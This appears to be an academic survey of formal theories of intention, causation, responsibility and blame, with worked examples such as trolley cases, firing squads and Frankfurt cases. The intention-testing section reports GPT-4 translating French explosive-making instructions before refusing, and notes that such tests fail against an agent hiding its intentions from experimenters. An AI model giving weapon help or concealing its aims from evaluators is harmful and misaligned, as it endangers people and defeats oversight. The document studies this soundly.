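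An agent intended an action if it performed that action, could have done something else, and had no option with a higher expected utility. A person having an epileptic seizure does not intend it, because they have no alternative. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that Davidson's climber likewise did not let go intentionally, because he could not have held on once the thought of dropping his companion had unnerved him. This is the right answer, but the modeller has to decide which actions were still open to the climber, and that is much of what needed explaining.

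The next part of the definition concerns the action's results. An agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing a if O is part of some set O′ (which may be O itself) that meets two conditions:

1. Expected utility of a ≤ the highest expected utility of any alternative in the reference set, if the variables in O′ keep the values that a would have given them.
2. No smaller set contained in O′ meets condition 1.

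The first condition means that if the agent would get these results whatever it chose, some alternative would be at least as good. The second excludes variables that aren't needed for the first to hold.

Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and does not expect to be caught. He does not care about Sibella but gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies, so planting the bomb is worth 100. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would also be worth 100, so Louis intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If only Sibella were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0, so her death is a side effect.

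If each death is instead worth 50 to Louis, the simple test fails. He would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella if Rufus were already doomed, and to kill Rufus if Sibella were, so he would seem to intend neither death. The full definition avoids this because O′ can contain both deaths. Planting the bomb is worth 100. Doing nothing is worth only 50 if one death is assured, but 100 if both are, so Louis intends to affect both.

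To intend a particular outcome, an agent must intend to affect the variable, consider that outcome a possible result of its action, and expect no higher utility from any other result it considers possible. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but intends only survival, even if the patient dies.

The reference set can change which outcomes count as intended. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, although another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2 and working itself −1, so the job he takes is worth 7. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because not working would be as good only if he got both anyway. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress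 his girlfriend, because the other job would be worth 9 if she were impressed anyway. This seems reasonable, since "why did you take that job?" can mean "rather than no job" or "rather than the other job".

In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man saves one stranger when he could have saved two, because saving two would have ruined his new shoes. If we compare what he did only with doing nothing, he intended only to save the stranger. To find that he also intended to protect his shoes, we have to include saving two in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including whatever society regards as the moral choice, but then a moral judgement helps determine what he intended, before we consider whether to blame him.

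### The trolley and the loop

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an agent pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. Suppose each death lowers the agent's utility by one. Pulling the lever then has a utility of −1, and not pulling it has a utility of −5.

To find out which results the agent intends, we fix each one as it would be if he pulled the lever, then work out the value of not pulling. If the five were going to survive anyway, not pulling would lead to no deaths and be worth 0, which is better than −1, so he intends to save the five. If the man were going to die anyway, not pulling would lead to six deaths, which is worse than −1, so he does not intend the man's death. Fixing both results would make not pulling worth −1, which satisfies condition 1, but fixing the survival of the five is enough on its own, so the pair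 fails condition 2.

In the loop variant, the side track rejoins the main track before the five people, and only hitting the man will stop the trolley. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that the result here depends on which variables the model includes. One model has separate variables for whether the trolley hits the man, whether he dies and whether the trolley stops in time. The other has no variable for the collision, so the man's death itself stops the trolley.

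| Case | Result held fixed | Value of not pulling | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | The five survive | 0 | Yes |
| Side track | The man dies | −6 | No |
| Loop, with a collision variable | The trolley hits the man | −1 | Yes |
| Loop, with a collision variable | The trolley stops in time | 0 | Yes |
| Loop, with a collision variable | The man dies | −6 | No |
| Loop, without a collision variable | The man dies | −1 | Yes |
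| Loop, without a collision variable | The trolley stops in time | 0 | Yes |

In the model with the collision, holding the man's death fixed does not help the five, because he could die of a heart attack somewhere else, which would not stop the trolley. In the model without the collision, only his death can save them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

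A killer could escape the charge of intending a death by thinking about it in finer detail, which is uncomfortable. But in both models of the loop, the agent intends something that involves the man, either his death or the collision that kills him. In the ordinary case the agent intends neither, because a collision on the side track doesn't save the five unless the trolley has left the main track. This difference fits the usual finding that people judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop. It also fits the doctrine of double effect, a moral rule that allows some harmful side effects but not harm as an end or a means.

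An agent can intend a death in the ordinary case too if they have a reason to want it. If the man on the side track is about to blow up ten other people, the agent intends both to kill him and to save the five.

### Intending an outcome only when one can affect it

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), the source of the example of Bob and his garage, keeps the idea of holding results fixed but changes how the definition picks out particular outcomes. Its main example is a program that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user keeps watching. The user watches anything addictive. Sometimes the user also falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the program, although the program cannot make this happen.

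Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count only the best possible result as intended. By their definition, the program therefore intends the user to "watch" while asleep but not while awake, even though it chose addictive videos so that the user would watch while awake. They had noticed a related problem with lotteries, where they thought it odd to say that someone who buys a ticket intends to win the top prize. They suggested "hopes" instead, and added that it might make sense to count every reasonably good result as intended.

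Ward and colleagues solve the problem by holding an outcome fixed only in some settings, where a setting is one way the exogenous variables might turn out. They also replace actions with policies. An agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if:

1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes, each paired with a set of settings that includes the given one.
2. Some alternative policy would have at least as much expected utility as π if those outcomes, in those settings, were what π would have made them.
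3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough.

Another policy becomes as good as showing addictive videos if we guarantee only that the user watches while awake. The third condition then excludes the settings in which the user is asleep, because in those settings the app would have kept running whatever the program did.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome it believes it cannot influence, and that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. Bob's fire leads to the payout, which he values. It also leads to the loss of Alice's car, but that loss does not lead to anything he values, so he does not intend it. The proofs cover models with a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a policy for a long series of actions.

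This definition is subjective because it uses the agent's own model of the world. In a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis does not know who the pedestrian is, so in his model, running over the pedestrian would not kill his uncle. He therefore does not intend the death.

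### Inferring intentions from behaviour

The beliefs and utilities of a machine-learning system are hard to read, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. Experimenters guarantee an outcome that the system's policy would have produced, and check whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and if no smaller set of outcomes and settings would have had this effect, the system intended the outcome.

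The two definitions coincide for a robustly optimal agent, meaning one that maximises expected utility whatever the experimenters change. Suppose the agent follows policy π but switches to another policy when the experimenters guarantee the outcomes. The guarantee does not change π's expected utility, because π already produced those outcomes. Since an optimal agent would not switch to a worse policy, the other policy must now be at least as good as π, which is the condition for subjective intention.

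In the other direction, suppose the agent subjectively intends the outcomes, so that guaranteeing them makes the alternative policy at least as good as π. If the alternative is better, an optimal agent has to switch to it. If the two are equally good, the agent might stay with π. To rule this out, the theorem also assumes that the agent follows π only when π earns strictly more than the alternative.

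Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural definition to the coin game that Langosco and colleagues described. The program kept running to the end of the level even when the coin was directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, which showed that it intended to get the coin. Strictly, one should also check whether the coin was one of several joint reasons, but Ward and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice.

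Ward and colleagues then tried the definition on the language model GPT-4. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call the emergency services and not try to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that the model intended to get the user to seek help. They also gave GPT-4 the goal of getting the user to say "banana". It hinted at the fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple". When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then changed its approach once the user had said it.

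In one demonstration that went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

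Both readings show that telling a model that an outcome is guaranteed can change more than the outcome. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives a general reason to expect this: changing the context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A better control would mention C-4 in both prompts and vary only whether the user already knows how to make it.

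In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) turned these demonstrations into a multiple-choice test. One question describes a user with a headache. If the model suggests a painkiller, the researchers ask again and add that the user has already taken one. The model scores a point if it chooses a helpful answer the first time and a different helpful answer the second time. Within each family, larger models tended to score higher, and GPT-4, two Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral models came close to a perfect score. In a separate test, no model consistently chose unethical means, such as spreading rumours about a boss, only when its goal required them.

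GPT-4 wrote the questions, so its own score is partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge. The scoring also rewards good advice as well as intention, because a model that switched from one harmful answer to another would get no credit. And a model could pass by never suggesting what the user has already done, which is as much a habit of sensible conversation as a sign of intention.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the same definition and calls it "behavioral rather than mentalistic", but judges intent from how a system was designed. The two methods would presumably give different results for the program in the coin game, whose designers wanted it to get coins.

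### Telling an agent that its action is useless

In the forum post *The Intentional Agency Experiment*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel proposes another way to break the link between an action and its result. He suggests leaving the outcome uncertain, rather than guaranteeing it, and telling the agent that its chosen action can no longer bring the outcome about.

The experimenter begins with a causal model of the world and a suspected goal, and asks the agent to choose an action. If the agent does not choose the action most likely to achieve the goal, she concludes that it does not have that goal. If it does, she tells it that this action has no chance of success and asks it to choose again. It should now pick the best remaining action, and so on. Suppose a mouse can enter any of four tunnels, which lead to cheese with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A mouse that wants cheese should work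 down the list in order, which a mouse choosing at random would do with probability 1/24. The more rounds the agent passes, the more agency Gietelink Oldenziel ascribes to it.

This test and the one from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner usually agree. Bob would not start the fire if he learned that his policy excluded arson, but he would start it if he learned that Alice had moved her car. The tests disagree about someone who wants to bring about a result personally, such as an avenger who wants to kill his enemy himself. He would still shoot if the enemy were about to die of an illness, so on the first test he does not intend the death. He would look for another weapon if he learned that his gun was loaded with blanks, so on the second test he does intend it. The second answer is clearly better. Adding a variable for "the avenger kills him" does not solve the first test's problem, because one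 cannot hold that variable fixed while supposing that the avenger does nothing.

The second test also has a problem when an agent has several reasons to act and any one of them would be enough. If Louis would plant the bomb to kill either victim alone, telling him that it cannot hurt Rufus will not stop him, even though he wants Rufus dead.

A commenter on the post objected that the procedure cannot distinguish an ant from a rock rolling into a bowl, because it shows what something does and not which actions were open to it. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that the test applies only to things one can ask to consider a hypothetical situation. This excludes both the rock and the ant, and he treats blocking an ant's path to sugar as only an approximation. He also accepts that the model fails for an agent that knows about the test and wants to deceive the experimenter. This is a serious limit, because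 the post begins with the wish to detect the intentions of a highly intelligent agent that is hiding them.

### Backups, certain harms and weak will

An agent sometimes takes two actions to bring about the same outcome. Suppose Louis thinks the bomb has a 0.9 chance of working, so he also poisons Rufus's drink with something equally reliable. The poison raises the chance of death from 0.9 to 0.99. If Rufus were sure to die anyway, Louis would not poison the drink, so the test correctly counts the death as an intended result of the poisoning.

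But if Louis is certain that the bomb will work, the poison makes no difference in his model, and the death is no longer an intended result of the poisoning. We can avoid this by treating the bomb and the poison as a single plan and comparing it with doing neither. This doesn't work when someone else provides the backup. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a man who poisons his victim although he may be certain that another person would otherwise persuade him to shoot the victim. They say that he intends to kill, but their own definition seems to imply the opposite, because the victim dies whatever the man does, and holding any outcome fixed would not make not poisoning more attractive.

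A different problem arises when an agent is certain that its action will have a result it does not want. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) discusses a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on the aircraft. He does not want the passengers to die, and he would plant the bomb even if they were all going to die of something else, so their deaths are not intended. English law still allows a jury to find that he intended to kill them if their deaths were virtually certain and he knew it. Lawyers call this oblique intent, as opposed to direct intent, where the result is what the person was aiming at.

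Ward and colleagues accept that they define only direct intent, and their definition matches the legal concept quite well. The law, like their definition, treats the means to a goal as intended. For example, a court found that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. In law, a person can also directly intend an unlikely outcome, as when an assassin hits a very distant target.

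A defender of the counterfactual test can therefore treat the aircraft bomber as someone who knowingly caused deaths he did not intend, and condemn him just as strongly. Oblique intent also needs a condition about knowledge. Ashton cites a proposal from the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law, under which the person must know that the result would ordinarily follow if he succeeded in his purpose. The phrase "if he succeeded" means that the condition can be met even if the bomb will probably not go off. A suggested exception would protect a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause injury but trying to prevent something worse. Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to cause harm as a side effect than to aim at it, so a test for direct intent alone would miss many of the harms they cause.

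The assumption that agents maximise expected utility causes a more basic problem. Suppose a smoker believes that, all things considered, it would be better not to light another cigarette, but lights one anyway. Not lighting it had a higher expected utility, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that he did not intend to light it, though he plainly did. One could reply that his real utility function must have favoured smoking, but the condition would then exclude nothing, because any behaviour fits some utility function.

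Habits raise the same difficulty for the behavioural definition. In contingency degradation, free pellets come close to guaranteeing that a rat gets food whether or not it presses the lever. By this definition, a rat that keeps pressing anyway does not intend to get food. That seems right for a rat acting out of habit, but less clearly right for a person who drives to work on a public holiday without thinking, since he may slow down, change lanes and avoid roadworks to get there.

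*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a looser definition from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who requires only that the agent wants a result, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The paper suggests that a program that learned by reward but never plans might qualify, though it concedes that this may be "stretching belief too far". Such a program could satisfy Duff's definition but fail the behavioural test, because it may not react without further training when someone guarantees the result.

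### Intentions as commitments

In 1987, the philosopher Michael Bratman offered a rival account, in which an intention is a commitment that settles what to do. Someone who has decided to drive to the coast on Saturday stops weighing up whether to go and starts working out how. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises the roles that intentions play on this account: the agent has to find a way to carry out its intentions, rules out other intentions that would conflict with them, and keeps track of whether its attempts are succeeding. An agent need not intend every side effect it expects, so Bratman would agree that Bob did not intend to destroy Alice's car.

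These roles can help with the loop. An agent who has pulled the lever has a reason not to warn the man, because the trolley will not stop if the man jumps clear. On the ordinary side track, the agent would be glad to see him jump. This suggests that in the loop the agent intends the collision. But if armour would let the man survive and still stop the trolley, the agent would have good reason to give it to him, so the agent is not committed to the man's death. Bratman's account therefore gives a reason to prefer the model with the collision variable, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice to the modeller.

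If Bratman is right, the counterfactual test misses at least three things. First, people have intentions long before they act on them. On Wednesday, the driver already intends to go to the coast on Saturday, but she has not yet taken an action whose results we could hold fixed. Second, an intention can settle a choice between equally good options. If two roads to the coast are equally good, the driver's beliefs and utilities don't favour either, but once she has chosen the northern road, she plans a lunch stop on it. Third, people tend not to reconsider their intentions. A perfect maximiser could recalculate every second and always do what was best. It would have many intended outcomes by the counterfactual test but no commitments.

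Ward and colleagues say that their definition does not cover intentions for the future. But in the appendix to *The Reasons that Agents Act*, they claim that it captures commitment, because choosing a policy commits an agent to its later decisions. This captures little of what Bratman meant by commitment. Having a policy does not explain why an agent sticks to it when it could reconsider. An optimal agent would follow the same policy even if it reconsidered at every step.

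In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque tried to formalise commitment by defining intention as "choice with commitment", using a logic of goals and beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner comment that this was hard partly because Cohen and Levesque considered plans over time. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that a leading textbook on multi-agent systems calls the attempt to formalise intention "the road to hell", and that researchers still have not agreed on a formal definition.

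Bratman's view need not be an objection to counterfactuals as such, because commitment also affects what an agent would do. Suppose the driver has chosen the northern road and then hears that the southern one is now a minute faster. If she is committed to her choice, she will probably ignore the news, whereas a pure maximiser will switch. If she hears instead that a bridge on the northern road has collapsed, both will switch. But a maximiser who needs time to replan would also ignore the faster route if working it out took longer than the minute saved. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to remove the effort of reconsidering, for instance by giving the driver a complete plan for the southern road, including where to stop for lunch, and see whether she still kept to the northern one.

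## Causal responsibility and degrees of blame

A driver who looks at his phone and hits a cyclist does not intend the injury, but most people would hold him responsible because he caused it. Theories of responsibility for outcomes therefore usually start from actual causation, which concerns what caused the outcome in a particular case. The general claim that phones cause accidents could be true even if something else had caused this one.

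Under the law's standard counterfactual test for actual causation, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened but for the act. This "but-for" test fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it, while Billy stands by with another rock and would have shattered the bottle if she had not thrown. The bottle would have shattered either way, so the test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw did not cause it to shatter.

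### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed an influential repair in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then simplified it. In the 2015 version, an event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set of other variables W, the outcome would not have happened if X had taken a different value while the variables in W kept the values they actually had.
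3. No smaller part of X = x meets conditions 1 and 2.

X can stand for several variables at once, and condition 3 removes any that contribute nothing. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. Condition 2 is the main test of causation. If W is empty, it is just the but-for test. Otherwise, we hold some of the actual circumstances fixed before asking what difference the event made.

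To apply this to the bottle, let ST be 1 if Suzy throws, BT be 1 if Billy throws and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't, so BT = 1 − ST, and BS is 1 if either of them throws. In fact, Suzy threw and Billy did not. If we set ST to 0 but keep BT at its actual value of 0, nobody throws and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause of the shattering.

The case is harder if both of them throw and Suzy's rock arrives first. Freezing Billy's throw no longer helps, because he did throw. Halpern adds a variable for each rock, representing whether it hits the intact bottle. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit, so in fact it did not hit. If we freeze that fact and suppose that Suzy had not thrown, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle,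 whichever other facts we freeze.

Earlier versions of the definition also let W take values that it did not actually have, so they counted some odd things as causes. In one example, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. The 2001 version counted A's loading as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C had not. The 2015 version avoids this by keeping B's and C's actions as they were.

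The stricter rule has a drawback when two events are each enough for an outcome. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) discusses two assassins whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. Saving the victim would require changing both shots, so the two shots together are the cause under the 2015 definition, and each is only part of it. Halpern accepts this and suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his sense. Beckers prefers to refine an older idea, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. Each shot is sufficient by itself, so each counts as a cause in its own right.

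The result can also depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch did not cause the train to arrive. But if the model has separate variables for "went left" and "went right", we can hold fixed that the train did not go left and suppose that the engineer had not flipped the switch. The train then takes neither track and never arrives, so flipping the switch was a cause in this model.

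Halpern would exclude this result because a train that fails to go left when the switch is set to the left is less normal than what actually happened. But the solution for Suzy also relies on an abnormal situation, in which Billy throws accurately, nothing is in the way, and his rock still does not hit. If we excluded that situation too, the 2015 definition would treat the two throws as parts of a joint cause, and Suzy would be no more a cause than Billy. The definition therefore needs a principled way to decide which abnormal situations to exclude.

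### Degrees of responsibility

Causation is all or nothing, but responsibility seems to come in degrees. Someone who votes for the winner of an election appears less responsible for the result if the winner had votes to spare. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this by counting the changes that would make the event critical, meaning that the outcome would pass the but-for test:

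Degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change. If the event is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is zero. Chockler and Halpern use the 2001 definition of causation, which allows such changes.

| Result of the vote | Other voters who would have to switch | Degree of each majority voter |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |
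| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 |

These degrees are not shares of a fixed total. They add up to 6 for the six winning voters at 6–5, but to about 1.8 for the eleven at 11–0. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) notes that the degree lies between 0 and 1 but does not behave like a probability. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the degree captures, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

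The degree of responsibility measures redundancy, so it also applies to machines. If any one of three components can do a job alone, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system can survive any two failures. People wouldn't infer from this that each component deserves a third of the credit.

Degree of responsibility also does not depend on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate "degree of blame", which is the agent's expected degree of responsibility across the situations it considers possible. In their example, ten marksmen in a firing squad all shoot at a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullet had been certain that his was a blank, his degree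 of blame would have been 0.

### Degree of blameworthiness

Chockler and Halpern's measures deliberately leave out what else the agent could have done. They comment that President Truman was partly to blame, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally would require considering his alternatives and where they might have led. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose definition of intention relies on a similar comparison of actions, put alternatives at the centre of their degree of blameworthiness. For an action a and an alternative a′:

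Blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

The difference δ is how much more likely the agent expected the outcome to be under a than under a′, or zero if it did not expect a to make the outcome more likely. The extra cost is how much more a′ would cost the agent than a, or zero if it would cost no more. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value over all alternatives a′.

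Cost matters because we do not usually blame people for refusing extreme sacrifices. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying, δ is 1, but few people would blame Bob for Tom's death.

One of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples involves a lever. If the agent does nothing, six people will die. If the agent pulls the lever, five of them will die anyway, but the sixth will have only a 0.2 chance of dying. Suppose at first that pulling it costs nothing and the agent does not pull it:

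Blameworthiness for the five deaths = 1 − 1 = 0

Blameworthiness for the sixth death = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

The agent is not to blame for the five deaths, even though a better action was available, because that action would not have been better for those five. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to how a prosecutor decides which outcomes to charge a defendant with.

Now suppose, for illustration, that the lever is hot enough to burn the agent's hand, at a cost of 30, and that N is 100:

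Blameworthiness for the sixth death = 0.8 × (100 − 30) / 100 = 0.56

If N were only 40, the result would be 0.2. The formula does not determine N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the weight of cost is somewhat subjective. If the agent could also have shouted a warning at no cost, leaving the sixth person with a 0.4 chance of dying, the comparison with shouting would give 0.6. The burn reduces the agent's blame for not pulling the lever but not for failing to shout, so the overall degree of blame would be 0.6, the higher of 0.56 and 0.6.

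An agent can have a high degree of blameworthiness without having acted wrongly. In the ordinary trolley problem, an agent who diverts the trolley to save five people has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for the death of the man on the side track, because he would have lived if the agent had done nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as one ingredient of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention, but do not give a formula for combining the three.

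Keeping the ingredients separate helps to explain some ordinary judgements. Suppose two men drive home equally drunk and only one hits a pedestrian. They had the same information when they set off, so they are equally blameworthy, but only one is an actual cause of an injury. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2008 study by Fiery Cushman, which found that people's judgements of how wrong an act is depend largely on the agent's state of mind, while their judgements of punishment also depend on what the agent caused.

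### Negligence

A drunk driver may sincerely believe that he is driving safely. If we calculated his blameworthiness from his own beliefs, it would be close to zero, as it would for anyone too careless to think about the risks. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allow us to replace the agent's probabilities with the ones the agent should have had.

Their other example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the literature on it, and whose patient dies because the drug is dangerous for people with a certain heart condition. The doctor thought the drug was harmless, so given his beliefs, no alternative would have made death less likely. Suppose that, according to the literature, the risk of death for such patients was 0.3, and that another drug with a risk of 0.02 was available at the same cost. The doctor's degree of blameworthiness is then 0.28 relative to the beliefs of a doctor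 who had read the literature.

We have to supply the probabilities in the formula ourselves, so we can't use it to work out what a reasonable doctor would have known. Chockler and Halpern say it is the lawyer's job to persuade a court to adopt the right set of beliefs. They also distinguish what the doctor believed at the time, and what he should have believed, from what he believes after the patient has died. By then he will think it more likely that the drug was dangerous, so if we used his later beliefs, we would blame him for not foreseeing something that became clear only after the death.

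Blaming the doctor for his earlier choice not to read the literature avoids an outside standard only if he suspected at the time that reading it might save a patient. If this never occurred to him, his blameworthiness for that choice is also zero, given his own beliefs. At some point, the analysis has to appeal to what people ought to find out, which is a moral or legal standard rather than a counterfactual about the agent.

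### Blaming groups

An individual's blameworthiness can also fall close to zero when many people cause a harm together. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so they all overfish and the fish die. Each was right to think that his own restraint would have made almost no difference, so each has a degree of blameworthiness close to zero, even though the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

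Friedenberg and Halpern compare what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating, perhaps by agreeing on fines or installing sensors. The formula has the same form as before, but the cost now includes the cost of coordinating. If no two fishermen spoke the same language, that cost might have been so high that the group's degree of blame would be close to zero. If they could easily have agreed on fines, the degree would be high.

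To divide the group's blame among its members, they use the Shapley value, a method from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine the members joining the group one at a time, and record how much each one adds to the group's blameworthiness. A member's share is the average of this amount over every possible order of joining. Suppose Ann could have achieved enough alone to give her a degree of 0.2, Ben could have achieved nothing alone, and together they have a degree of 0.8:

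Ann's share = (0.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.5

Ben's share = (0 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.3

Friedenberg and Halpern choose this method because it is the only one that satisfies three requirements. The shares must add up to the whole group's blame, they must not depend on the members' names, and a member who contributes more to the blameworthiness of every group must not get a smaller share.

They apply the method to a committee of seven that rejects a bill everyone wanted to pass. One member who voted no believed beforehand that each of her colleagues had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that members could raise these chances by pressuring one another. Given these beliefs, the committee's degree of blame is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If changing her own vote had cost her a quarter as much, her degree would have been 0.120. If she had believed that pressure was less effective, the committee's degree would have fallen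 to 0.317, but hers would have risen slightly, to 0.079, because her own vote would have mattered more.

If the fishermen's shares cannot total more than 1 and all 100 are alike, none can have more than 0.01. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives a similar result. If all 100 overfish, 90 others would have to stop before one man's choice became critical, so his degree of responsibility is 1/91. Someone who thinks that each fisherman deserves serious blame will find both numbers too low. Others deny that blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher D. E. Cooper, who argued that a group's fault may be like the flavour of a stew, which no single ingredient accounts for.

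### Causing an outcome and being able to prevent it

Some researchers who study multi-agent systems hold a group responsible for an outcome if the group caused it, while others do so if the group had a strategy that would have prevented it. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects these two approaches by turning a causal model into a game. The agents move in causal order, so if one agent's action depends on another's, the dependent agent moves later.

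In their example, a car has a distracted driver and an obstacle ahead. A detector signals to a driving assistant, which brakes and avoids a collision. In the game, the detector could have stayed silent. The assistant would then have kept going, as the causal model prescribes, and the car would have crashed. The detector thus had a strategy that would have led to a different outcome, and its signal was a but-for cause of the safe one.

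Kerkhove and colleagues prove the general result that if a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome, the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided that everyone else acted as the model prescribes. They also claim the converse, but they do not check that the group's actions contain nothing superfluous, as the definition of a cause requires. The converse therefore seems to need the extra condition that no smaller group could have prevented the outcome. Otherwise, adding a bystander to the group would make the bystander's behaviour part of the cause.

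The connection is weaker for causes that fail the but-for test. If Billy is standing by to throw, Suzy has no strategy that would save the bottle. She has one only in an altered game in which Billy never throws. An investigator must already know which facts to hold fixed to build that game, so the theorem cannot be used to discover such causes. The theorem also covers only models without chance or feedback loops. More importantly for responsibility, an agent can cause an outcome it could not have prevented, as Suzy does here.

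### Frankfurt cases

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used agents of this sort to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version of his 1969 example, Black wants Jones to kill Smith and waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith's drink. If Jones does not, Black will persuade him to shoot Smith instead. Jones poisons the drink for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. If Black's persuasion was certain to work, Jones would have killed Smith either way, but he seems just as responsible as if Black had not existed.

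The measures described so far give conflicting results, which also depend on what Jones believes. The table assumes that the poison is certain to work and ignores costs.

| Measure | Jones has never heard of Black | Jones is certain that Black would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause of Smith's death | No | No |
| Halpern-Pearl cause | Yes | Yes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of blameworthiness | 1 | 0 |

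Black plays the same part as Billy. He did not intervene, so we can hold that fact fixed and suppose that Jones had not used the poison. Smith then survives, which makes the poisoning a cause. Nothing else has to change to make the poisoning critical, so Jones's degree of responsibility is 1.

Jones's blameworthiness depends on what he expected to happen if he left the drink alone. If he had never heard of Black, he expected Smith to live. If he thought there was a 0.3 chance that Black would make him kill Smith anyway, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.7. If he was certain that Black would do so, it is zero, however much he wanted Smith dead.

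Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable. They compare Jones to a man who votes for a candidate whom the army will install whatever the result, and add that nobody can really be certain of such a thing. That uncertainty makes zero blame less likely to arise in practice but no more plausible when it does, since a Jones who knew about Black and cheerfully used the poison would still seem to deserve blame.

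Beckers offers a partial remedy by combining the degree of blameworthiness with a proposal by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. In their proposal, agents are responsible for an outcome they cause if they believed that another action would have been less likely to cause it. An assassin who is sure that his partner will also shoot cannot make the victim's death less likely, so his degree of blameworthiness is zero. But he can avoid being one of its causes by not shooting, so Braham and van Hees hold him responsible. For Beckers, agents should first make the bad outcome as unlikely as they can and then, if possible, minimize the chance that they cause it.

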